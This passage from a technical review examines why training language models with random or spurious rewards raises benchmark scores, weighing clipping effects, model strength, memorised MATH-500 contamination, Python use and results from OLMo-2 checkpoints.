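A second theorem adds the upper clipping limit. With the settings Chen and colleagues chose, the terms present without clipping can raise entropy by at most about $0.5\times10^{-7}$ per update, while clipping lowers it by at least $2.0\times10^{-7}$, so entropy falls overall. The theorem doesn't cover the lower limit, which has the opposite effect.

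This entropy calculation undermines Chen and colleagues' argument that clipping is negligible, because here they compare average effects instead of absolute sizes, and clipping outweighs everything else. The two calculations also rest on incompatible assumptions. To get the bound of 17, they assume that the rarest token has a probability of $10^{-6}$, which implies that no token's ratio can exceed its upper limit by more than 0.45. For the entropy result, they assume a probability of $10^{-7}$ and an average excess of about 10. If they used $10^{-7}$ for the bound too, it would drop from 17 to about 0.002 and would no longer show that the raw term is larger.

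Both calculations also apply the learning rate to an idealised policy with a separate parameter for every token in every context. In a real network, the same parameters affect many tokens, so the numerical results are rough guides at best. The measured entropy curves don't depend on these assumptions.

### Lower entropy does not reliably raise accuracy

If clipping raised accuracy by making the model more decisive, lower entropy should go with higher scores. Chen and colleagues cite an empirical formula by Cui and colleagues that predicts this:

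$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal{H}}+b,\qquad a>0,$$

where $R$ is performance, $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. Their own results don't follow it. On DeepScaleR, the model improved in many unclipped runs while its entropy rose.

They next trained the same model on past AIME problems, which are harder. With clipping, entropy fell, but accuracy fluctuated without improving much over 20 passes through the data. Without clipping, entropy rose, and some runs improved while others got worse.

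Clipping concentrates the model's outputs on its most common approach, which lowers entropy whether or not that approach is right. This can help when the approach works but do harm on harder problems, where it may fail.

### The explanation based on model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. They noticed that training was smoother for models that started near 70% accuracy than for those near 50%.

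Their explanation measures how much advantage random rewards divert from correct rollouts. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward, then add up the results for the correct rollouts. With a perfect checker this total is $n(G-n)/G$. The misdirected advantage $D$ is the difference between that ideal total and the total that the coins produce. Its average and variance are

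$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{n(G-n)}{G},\qquad\operatorname{Var}(D)=\frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

Take a group of 16 with 12 correct rollouts and four wrong ones. A perfect checker rewards only the 12. The average reward is 0.75, so each correct rollout is 0.25 above it and the ideal total is 3. Now suppose that the coins reward five of the correct rollouts and three of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.5, and the total for the correct rollouts is

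$$5\times0.5-7\times0.5=-1.$$

The misdirected advantage is therefore $3-(-1)=4$. If every coin had landed the other way, seven correct rollouts and one wrong one would have received rewards. The total would have been +1, and the misdirected advantage would have been $3-1=2$. These two outcomes are equally likely, and the average of 4 and 2 is 3, which matches the formula.

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Average misdirected advantage | Standard deviation |
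|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Chen and colleagues infer that strong models suffer less damage and so are more likely to improve. The formula supports the claim about damage only for models that are right more than half the time. It is symmetric around one half, so a model with four correct rollouts out of 16 loses exactly as much as one with 12.

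With coin-flip rewards, the total advantage of the correct rollouts averages zero, however strong the model is. The average misdirected advantage therefore always equals the total a perfect checker would have given them. A strong model loses less only because that total is smaller. The formula can explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

Chen and colleagues refine the account by separating two mistakes, rewarding a wrong rollout and failing to reward a correct one. When most rollouts are correct, there are more chances to miss a correct one than to reward a wrong one. With 12 correct rollouts out of 16, wrongly given rewards outnumber wrongly withheld ones in about 1% of groups, compared with 40% when half of the rollouts are correct. However, their proof shows that the average misdirected advantage is the same whichever mistake is more common in the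 group, so this refinement doesn't provide an upward push either.

A model's strength could still matter for a reason outside the formula. A strong model's most common approach usually works, so making common approaches more frequent would help a strong model more often than a weak one. Clipping could have this effect, but that would not explain the gains without clipping.

*Mirage or Method?* independently links unusual results, such as those from spurious rewards, to how well the pretrained model already handles the task. It measures this by pass@k, whereas Chen and colleagues' formula uses the share of correct rollouts. The two measures can differ because a model that seldom succeeds on a single attempt can still have a high pass@k. Experiments on OLMo checkpoints test more directly whether model strength explains these results.

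### Runs on a distilled Llama model

Chen and colleagues tested their account outside the Qwen2.5-Math family by training R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by its reasoning model R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, the gradients became extremely large and the score collapsed.

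With clipping, the same model improved about as much as Qwen did in its successful runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping mainly keeps training stable by limiting how far the policy can move. In these runs, clipping could prevent a collapse and let a gain last without causing the gain.

This model and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, also made early gains on past AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not make similar gains on MATH-500. The pattern fits the explanation based on model strength, but these models also differ in size, earlier training and answer length. The distilled Llama model was limited to 8,192 tokens per answer. If some of its answers reached that limit, training could have raised its score just by shortening them.

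Chen and colleagues use the Llama and Qwen results to argue that contamination doesn't explain the gains. Yet they state that the distilled Llama model's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. In an appendix, they describe the Llama and QwQ families as uncontaminated because nobody has reported contamination in them.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have seen the benchmark too, but it gained less, which suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce a large improvement. To show that a model can improve without contamination, Chen and colleagues would need to find a gain on problems that neither the model nor its teacher could have seen.

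## Memorised benchmarks and the Qwen gains

Random rewards may have raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score only by making the model recall solutions from its pretraining data more often. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a July 2025 paper by a group led from Fudan University, argues this. Its evidence that the model had seen the benchmark is strong, but it is much less clear that recall produced the gain.

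### Completing a question from its opening words

The Fudan group cut each test problem short and had the model continue it, always taking the most probable next token. They counted how often the model reproduced the missing part of the question exactly, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. In one example, they gave Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the original question, which asks how many such $n$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power, then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question about divisors.

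The table gives the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rest of question reproduced | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answer | Llama3.1-8B: rest of question reproduced | Llama3.1-8B: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
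| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5 completed the second half of MATH-500 problems word for word more than half the time. Guessing cannot explain that, so its training data almost certainly included MATH-500. It could not complete any questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model's release. Shao and colleagues likewise found that random rewards helped much more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025.

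The comparison of answers is less fair to Llama than the comparison of questions. Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the MATH-500 problems when it saw them in full, so we can learn little from its 2.4% on partial problems. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved 43.6% of the full problems, still got 15.0% right from the first 60% of the text. It kept about a third of its full score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

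A model might also remember only the question, complete it, and then solve it normally. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of the full problems under the same settings. If it had also solved 72.2% of the questions it completed, it would have answered about $0.546\times0.722\approx39\%$ of the shortened problems correctly, not 53.6%. So it probably remembers some solutions too, although the questions it completed may be easier than average. On AIME 2024 it answered four of the 30 questions correctly whether it saw 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the text.

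### Why a model that remembers the test starts at 49%

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score of 49.4% on MATH-500 before training looks oddly low if the model had already memorised so much of the benchmark. Part of the explanation is the chat template, the fixed text and markers that software wraps around a user's question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B never learned to work with one in pretraining. In the Fudan group's tests, adding the template cut its score from 72.2% to 50.6% on full problems and from 53.6% to 20.2% on problems shortened to 60% of their length. The drop was larger on the shortened problems, so the template seems to interfere with recall in particular.

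With random rewards, the model reached 70.8% in Shao and colleagues' runs, slightly below the untrained model's score with no template. The Fudan group conclude that most of the apparent gain is adaptation to the template. This is consistent with the effect of placeholder text, which also brought the untrained model close to 70%. We can't tell from either result whether the model recalls its answers or works them out when the prompt doesn't interfere.

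### New arithmetic problems

To test the model on problems it could not have seen, the Fudan group wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions, and named the resulting dataset RandomCalculation. The program starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then joins shorter expressions with a randomly chosen operation. A five-step expression, for instance, can consist of a one-step and a three-step expression with a division sign between them. The group made 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

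$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2=8586.00036544592.$$

The model almost never gets every decimal of such an answer right, so a 0-or-1 reward would be 0 nearly every time and GRPO would have nothing to compare. The group therefore used a graded reward. For a model's answer $a$ and the true answer $b$,

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right),$$

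where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 to the problem above earns 0.9998, and 8587 earns 0.50. An answer of 8000 still earns 0.47, because it is within 7% of the true value. The results are average rewards on this scale, so they are not comparable with the share of problems solved.

The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, with 700 for training and 300 for testing. With the graded reward, the model improved steadily and overtook a demanding baseline, the best reward among 16 attempts by the untrained model. Rewarding answers by a fair coin flip made training unstable and brought at most marginal gains, as did rewarding matches with the model's own common wrong answers. The group attribute these small gains, which faded on the ten-step problems, to learning the answer format. A reward that favoured wrong answers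 quickly ruined the model.

The Fudan group argue that this rules out Qwen's mathematical strength as the cause of the MATH-500 gain, since a strong model should also have improved on new problems. The test is weaker than they suggest, because RandomCalculation problems also require long decimal calculations, while competition problems mostly reward finding the right method. If none of the model's existing habits work for ten steps of decimal arithmetic, random rewards have nothing useful to strengthen, with or without contamination. The group also changed the training problems. A closer comparison would train on DeepScaleR as before and test on new problems written in the style of MATH-500.

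Their other evidence has a similar weakness. After training with random rewards, the model's MATH-500 responses overlapped much more with its earlier ones (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) than its responses to RandomCalculation did (about 0.25). The digits in its MATH-500 answers also had high probabilities both before and after training. The group infer that the clipping bias Shao and colleagues describe strengthens these memorised digits. But a model that has worked through a standard problem correctly will also be confident about the final number and tend to use similar wording each time. The argument also depends on clipping, and Chen and colleagues saw gains without it.

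### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, searched for the parts of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that recall might depend on. They began with perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For an answer $Y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ and a question $X$,

$$\text{PPL}(Y\mid X)=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})\right).$$

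If the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the answer's perplexity is 4. If training raises those probabilities to 0.8 and 0.45, the perplexity falls to about 1.7.

During training, Qwen's perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the whole text, including the question, rose. Yan and colleagues call this the perplexity paradox and take it as a sign that the model had started to go straight from familiar questions to memorised answers. Both measures rose in Llama and OLMo, so only the fall in answer perplexity is specific to Qwen. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

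These measurements come from checkpoints that Shao and colleagues trained on incorrect labels, so applying them to coin-flip rewards is an inference. Unlike a coin flip, an incorrect-label reward also favours finished answers, which could by itself lower the answers' perplexity. The high perplexity on LiveMathBench suggests that better formatting isn't the whole explanation, but someone would have to repeat the measurements on checkpoints trained with coin-flip rewards to be sure.

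#### Patching and other ways to locate the effect

Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28 layers. Each has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the result. Many researchers regard the feed-forward blocks as the model's main store of facts. Yan and colleagues used activation patching to see which blocks mattered. They ran the untrained model on a problem, replaced one block's output with the trained model's output from the same block, and checked whether the model then gave the correct answer.

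Patching feed-forward blocks restored much more accuracy than patching attention. The effect stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that later layers adapt to the new signal. They argue that patches fail from layer 21 because the untrained model's remaining layers cannot use the altered signal.

The patching curve alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20, since earlier layers restored accuracy too. To identify these layers, Yan and colleagues also compare problems the model got wrong before training and right afterwards with problems it got right both times. The internal states for the two groups moved apart fastest in layers 18 to 20, and a simple classifier that used these states to distinguish the groups did best at layer 20. In one problem they traced in detail, an early sign of the correct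 answer, "4", appeared at layer 19, and layer 23 then strongly favoured it. In an attempt that ended with the wrong answer, the signal at layer 19 was weaker.

Yan and colleagues call the problems that flipped from wrong to right "leakage" samples. But a problem can flip because the model recalled its answer, switched to Python or stopped repeating itself, so the measurements may have located any of these changes.

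#### Restoring the old layers

Yan and colleagues then put the untrained model's feed-forward weights back into selected layers of the trained model and retested the flipped problems:

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

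Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed more of the gain, as their account predicts. Accuracy hardly changed on either the problems the model had solved all along or the flipped LiveMathBench problems.

Two details fit less well. The untrained model solved 78% of the flipped MATH-500 problems in this test, although Yan and colleagues chose those problems because the model had got them wrong, so the outcome on many of them must depend on the prompt or on chance. The effect was also larger on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, yet the Fudan group found almost no sign that Qwen had memorised MinervaMath. Yan and colleagues report that the model completed the flipped MinervaMath questions more often after training than before. Still, if layers 18 to 20 matter most on a benchmark with so little evidence of contamination, they may hold something broader than stored answers.

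Yan and colleagues also kept only the trained versions of layers 18 to 22 and restored everything else to its untrained state. This model scored 46% on MinervaMath, below the untrained model's 50%. These layers contribute to the gain but cannot produce it alone.

#### Turning neurons up and down

A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output in proportion to how active it is. Yan and colleagues picked ten neurons per layer, favouring those that were very active and whose patterns promoted the tokens of the correct answer. They then scaled the activity of these neurons up or down while the model wrote its responses. At layer 18, scaling it down lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and scaling it up raised accuracy by 4.4 points.

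Boosting neurons that promote the correct answer could well raise the score whether or not the model has memorised anything. The best evidence against this objection is that the same procedure had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench. But the effects are small, and a scan of all 28 layers shows swings at least as large in some layers outside layers 18 to 20. Accuracy in that scan changes in steps of 2.5 points, which is consistent with a test of about 40 questions, so many of the swings may be noise.

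A more selective version of the experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the gain depends on these neurons. Yan and colleagues used a classifier at layer 19 to flag prompts that looked memorised, and halved the activity of 50 neurons only for those prompts. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had flipped from wrong to right, and the model then failed 19 of the 128. Halving the activity may not block recall completely, so at least 19 problems depended on it, but the experiment leaves about 85% of the gain unexplained. The classifier flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions and none of the 100 from LiveMathBench, which supports the idea that it detects familiar problems.

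Evidence from other Qwen models is mixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 flipped problems from 39.5% to 2.6%. Qwen3-8B also completes benchmark questions from memory, but patching it produced no peak in the middle layers, and the results looked more like those for Llama and OLMo.

### Gains on problems the model had not seen

Memorisation can't explain a gain on new problems. Yan and colleagues found a small gain of this kind on LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that training made the model present its solutions in a more standard form and use abilities it already had. Mao and colleagues report that training with random rewards also improved results on newly generated arithmetic problems.

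*Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026) has the most direct evidence against contamination as a full explanation of the Qwen gains. It proposes that spurious rewards help when a model is already good at a task, as measured by pass@k. The paper tests Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles, after separate training on DeepScaleR and on a set of synthetic puzzles. Each model trained for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using an upper clipping limit of 0.28.

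The important tests are the Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, a set of puzzles with invented rules that make prior knowledge less useful. Both models have a high pass@k on these parts, but neither could complete a single shortened question from them. KOR-Bench came out in October 2024, after both models.

| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: random | Qwen: correct | Llama: before | Llama: random | Llama: correct |
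|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Counterfactual | 17.2% | 30.8% | 79.6% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.8% |
| SynLogic | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| BBH | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% | 38.6% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0% | 6.8% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 23.6% | 34.4% |

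The Hong Kong group rates Qwen and Llama as strong on Operation and Counterfactual and weak on the last three tests. It rates only Qwen as strong on MATH-500. Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation, a gain of 26.4 points, which is far too large to be chance on a test of what appear to be 250 problems. Llama's gain of 8.8 points is only about twice its standard error. The paper gives one score per setting, so it is unclear how much either gain would vary between seeds.

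The proposed link to pass@k is less secure than the finding that contamination isn't necessary. Qwen improved on SynLogic under random rewards despite being weak at it, while its score on BBH fell by 12.5 points even though it started higher there than on Operation. The group judge a model's strength by pass@k, not its single-attempt score, so the BBH result doesn't contradict them outright. But they set no numerical threshold for "strong", so anyone applying their rule to a new task would have to choose one.

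Writing Python code doesn't explain these gains either. Llama used no code on Operation before or after training with random rewards. Qwen2.5-7B used code slightly more often on MATH-500 after this training (94.2%, up from 89.1%), but Shao and colleagues found that this model was less accurate when it used code. They also saw no clear gain from random rewards in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, so the 16.7-point increase here may depend on the training setup.

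A possible explanation is that training made each model's most common answer even more common. The Hong Kong group also recorded how often the most common of 16 answers was correct before this training. For Qwen this was 46.0% on Operation and 54.2% on MATH-500, fairly close to its scores after random-reward training. Llama's figure on Operation was 73.6%, a little above its score of 69.2% after training. But Llama's most common answer was also correct on 46.3% of MATH-500 problems, and random rewards lowered its score there. Having a most common answer that is often correct may help, but it evidently doesn't guarantee a gain.

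### How recall and Python could work together

Recall and a change of strategy can occur together. The Fudan group found that when Qwen completed a shortened question from memory, it sometimes continued with valid Python that it never ran. Its training data may therefore have included web pages with benchmark problems and Python solutions. If so, a training run that makes Python more common also makes the model more likely to start writing a solution it has seen. On unfamiliar problems, writing Python could help the model organise a calculation. Shao and colleagues' measurements of code use would look the same whether the model was recalling a solution or organising a calculation.

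This would also explain why simple tests give conflicting results. Suppressing recall should remove only part of the gain, as Yan and colleagues found. Forcing the model to use Python should raise its score without any training, as Shao and colleagues found, and some of that increase could come from recall.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, come closest to separating these effects, although they used informative rewards. They continued pretraining four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma3 models on 25 billion tokens, once with five copies of the test problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (programming) and once without them. The contaminated models scored much higher just after seeing the test problems, but their advantage had almost vanished by the end of pretraining.

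Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions with GRPO on separate, clean problems, and the contaminated one regained an advantage of roughly two to four points. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring back memorised material that a test run beforehand would miss. The contaminated models also did somewhat better on related tests they had not seen, so contamination had taught them more than the answers. The two-to-four-point advantage is much smaller than Qwen's 21-point gain, but these models were smaller and saw each test problem only five extra times.

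### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers could repeat this design with coin-flip rewards and add a second factor. They would prepare four versions of one model, varying whether the pretraining data includes the test problems and whether it includes many or few Python solutions to other problems. After training each version on the coin-flip rewards with several seeds, they would test it on the original test problems and on copies with the numbers changed so that memorised answers are wrong.

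| Source of the gain | Leaked problems | Copies with new numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | Only contaminated models improve | No gain, and the old answers appear more often |
| Python alone | Models with many Python examples improve, contaminated or not | The same models improve by a similar amount |
| Python that also triggers recall | Models with many Python examples improve, and contaminated ones improve most | Smaller gains, with some old answers in the contaminated models |

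To measure an effect of recall as small as the one Kocyigit and Yildirim found, researchers would need thousands of leaked problems.

A smaller version of this experiment needs no new pretraining. Researchers could change the numbers in the MATH-500 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete from memory, then test the untrained model and several random-reward checkpoints on them, both normally and with Python blocked. If the checkpoints gave the original answers to the changed problems more often than the untrained model did, that would be direct evidence that random rewards had strengthened recall. If they solved the changed problems more often, and this advantage disappeared with Python blocked, the Python strategy would explain the gain.

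## OLMo checkpoints trained on random rewards

Ideally, researchers would test how a model's earlier training affects its response to random rewards by varying only that training. Mao and colleagues came close to this in *Probe with Participation Trophies* without any new pretraining. They used OLMo-2-7B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved at different points in training). They ran the same coin-flip training from 37 checkpoints. Large gains appeared only in runs from later checkpoints. Some of these runs improved by more than 60 points, but more than half ended below where they began.

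### Public checkpoints and newly generated problems

OLMo-2-7B was pretrained on 3,896 billion tokens, then mid-trained on a smaller, higher-quality mixture with a falling learning rate. Mao and colleagues tested 25 checkpoints from pretraining and 12 from a mid-training run of 50 billion tokens. All 37 have the same architecture and number of parameters, so they differ only in how much they were trained and on what data.

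A program generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, 800 for training and 200 for testing. In one, the task is to work out how much change Victor gets from 84 dollars after buying three pages at 8 dollars each. Because the problems are new, a model is unlikely to have memorised their answers, but its training data may have included many similar problems. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which texts were in a model's training data, lists the contents of the mid-training mixture, which include the GSM8K training problems and TinyGSM-MIND, a much larger set of synthetic mathematics text written by a Qwen2.5 model.

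Each run made 500 updates, each on four rollouts for one problem, for a total of 2,000 rollouts. The main runs of Shao and colleagues used about 307,000. Mao and colleagues froze the original parameters and trained small added matrices (LoRA adapters). Because each group of rollouts was used for only one update, tokens rarely fell outside the clipping range. In the main experiments, this happened in 0.24% of steps. It never happened in an earlier batch of 55 runs, yet five of that batch's 15 random-reward runs with groups of four gained more than ten points. Clipping therefore can't be necessary for such gains.

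The random-reward runs also had a small extra term, modelled on the KL penalty, that the correct-reward runs lacked. As Mao and colleagues implemented it, this term slightly lowers the probability of whatever the model has just written, rather than pulling the model towards the reference copy. Its effect need not average to zero, so it may have added a weak but consistent push that did not come from the random rewards.

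### Three stages of response

Mao and colleagues describe three stages and illustrate them with three checkpoints. The averages below cover four runs with correct rewards and eight with coin-flip rewards.

| Checkpoint | Score before | Average after correct rewards | Average after coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Pretraining, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% |
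| Mid-training, 5 billion tokens further | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% |

The paper calls the first checkpoint dormant because neither reward helps it much. The second is called receptive because it improves greatly when the reward identifies correct answers but little otherwise. The third is called autodidactic, or self-taught, because it can improve without a reward that identifies correct answers.

Other research supports the idea that a model becomes receptive to reinforcement learning well before its training ends. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to its intermediate checkpoints. Reinforcement learning worked on very early checkpoints, and on harder problems the choice of pretraining data mattered more than model size.

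The OLMo-2 checkpoints at 462 billion and 839 billion tokens both solve 3.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning. With correct rewards, the best of four runs reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55% from the later one. The averages were 5.3% and 31.1%, so the difference doesn't depend on one lucky run. However, four pairs of runs are too few for a conventional significance test, and later checkpoints did not always give better results. The best run reached 72.5% from the checkpoint at 1,259 billion tokens but only 19.5% from the one at 1,469 billion.

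Equal scores may also hide an existing difference in ability. At the end of pretraining, OLMo-2 often answers the question and then invents another one, and the grader may score a number from the invented question instead. When Mao and colleagues ignored everything from the start of the new question, that checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. Much of its apparent gain from correct rewards may therefore come from learning to stop after the first answer. The same rule raised the early mid-training checkpoint's score only from 13.5% to 14.5%. Mao and colleagues could not apply it to all the trained models because they lacked the complete outputs.

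Formatting affects the random-reward results too. Fifteen coin-flip runs from mid-training checkpoints ended at 50% or higher under the main grading rule, which accepts a number in several formats. The prompt asks for the answer on a separate line after four hash marks. When Mao and colleagues required that line, all 15 runs scored below 50%, and 11 scored zero. Many answers were right, but the models had stopped using the requested format.

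Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, gave a similar order of stages. Full solutions became useful at earlier checkpoints than solutions with the numbers hidden. Supervised fine-tuning uses no rewards or clipping, so the order may reflect the model's development more than any feature of GRPO. The comparison is rough because Mao and colleagues had to recover 22 of the scores from an old figure.

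### Identical responses and identical coin flips

A later checkpoint could benefit more from random rewards because it writes better rollouts, or because training on the same rollouts improves it more. To separate these possibilities, Mao and colleagues used identical text to train the last pretraining checkpoint and the one 5 billion tokens into mid-training.

Each checkpoint generated four responses to each of 500 problems. Mao and colleagues then trained each checkpoint on each set of responses, which made four runs, and repeated the whole procedure 16 times. In each repetition, all four runs used the same table of coin flips and the same initial adapter values. None of the runs used clipping or a KL-style term.

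| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Average after | Average gain | Runs that gained over 10 points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 3.1% | +0.6 | 0 of 16 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 18.0% | +4.5 | 3 of 16 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 5.4% | +2.9 | 2 of 16 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 27.2% | +13.7 | 6 of 16 | 57.0% |

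When trained on the same responses with the same rewards, the mid-training checkpoint gained more on average than the pretraining checkpoint. It gained 3.9 points more when the responses came from the pretraining checkpoint and 10.7 points more when they came from the mid-training checkpoint. The two runs in each pair rewarded the same right and wrong answers, so the difference can't be explained by the number of correct rollouts, which the model-strength account relies on.

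The evidence that the mid-training checkpoint changes more is stronger than the evidence that it improves more. Mao and colleagues planned six statistical tests in advance, and only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. On the pretraining checkpoint's responses, the mid-training checkpoint's score moved up or down by an average of 13.6 points, compared with 1.8 points for the pretraining checkpoint. The tests for improvement were inconclusive. The 95% interval for the 10.7-point advantage runs from 3.3 to 19.0 points, which is encouraging, but the interval for the 3.9-point advantage includes zero.

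The contrast between the checkpoints is sharper when the grader ignores invented follow-up questions. Under that rule, the mid-training checkpoint rose from 14.5% to about 39%, both with its own responses and with the other checkpoint's. The pretraining checkpoint fell from 41.5% to 28.8% with its own responses and to 21.2% with the other checkpoint's. It had seemed almost unaffected under the main rule only because its score started so low. Nobody has validated the alternative rule, but these results suggest that random updates damaged a useful habit in the pretraining checkpoint and displaced an unhelpful one in the mid-training checkpoint.

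That second habit may involve the answer format. Before training, 93.5% of the mid-training checkpoint's responses contained a marked final answer, and afterwards only about half did. The checkpoint may often have written its marked answer with too little working. If so, using the format less would let it write out more of the calculation. Mao and colleagues did not test this, but a simple check would be to ask the untrained checkpoint for working without a marked answer.

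### Prompts made of random tokens

Random rewards could still help a model by giving it practice on real problems. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained the last mid-training checkpoint on five kinds of prompt, then tested every run on the same 200 arithmetic problems. Four kinds kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". The fifth was a string of random tokens with no instruction or labels. Before training, the checkpoint scored 20.5%.

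| Training prompts | Runs | Best | Average | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Real problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 55.5% | 15.6% | 2 | 6 |
| Questions from unrelated exams | 16 | 86.5% | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

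The best run with random tokens and the instruction reached 68.5%, although its training prompts contained no coherent problem. Without the instruction, no run ended above 23%. The adapters changed by similar amounts with and without the instruction, but the changes made without it had little effect on arithmetic.

A plausible reason is that every test problem comes with the same instruction. Training on prompts that contain this instruction changes what the model tends to write after it, whatever the question. Training on unrelated strings should affect test answers less, because it mostly changes what the model writes after strings like those.

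Keeping the instruction made the results more variable, but not better on average. Scores changed by an average of 12.6 points, up or down, with the instruction and 1.1 points without it, and the change was larger with the instruction in all 32 pairs of runs. The average score with the instruction fell to 17.5%, three points below the start. Four runs with the instruction made large gains and none without it did, but that difference could easily be chance ($p=0.125$). The prompts without the instruction also left out digits and words such as "problem" and "answer", so the experiment doesn't isolate the instruction's effect.

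Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B also changed more with the instruction. Qwen's best run went from about 44% to 91.5%, and its average rose to 50.8%. Llama's best run reached 64%, but its average fell from 25.5% to 16.6%.

### A formal definition of reachability

Mao and colleagues want to measure how far a model can improve, which its current score doesn't reveal. They call this reachability. Take a checkpoint $\theta_0$, a performance measure $J$ and a training budget $B$. Let $\mathfrak A$ be a family of permitted training procedures, with rules for the data, the feedback, when to stop and which result to keep. If procedure $\mathcal A$ produces the checkpoint $\mathcal A_B(\theta_0;U)$, where $U$ stands for all the random choices in the run, then

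$$\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal A\in\mathfrak A}\mathbb E_U\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0;U))\big],\qquad \Delta_{\text{reach}}(\theta_0)=\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0)-J(\theta_0).$$

The supremum is the highest average result that the permitted procedures can achieve or approach. A procedure that does very well in one run out of eight and fails in the other seven gets credit only for its average across all eight.

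No one can try every procedure, so Mao and colleagues measure one of them. They restrict the family to procedures that never use the correct answers, then run GRPO with coin-flip rewards. Its average gain, $\Delta_{\text{rand}}$, can't exceed what the best procedure in the family achieves:

$$\Delta_{\text{rand}}(\theta_0)\le\Delta_{\text{reach}}(\theta_0).$$

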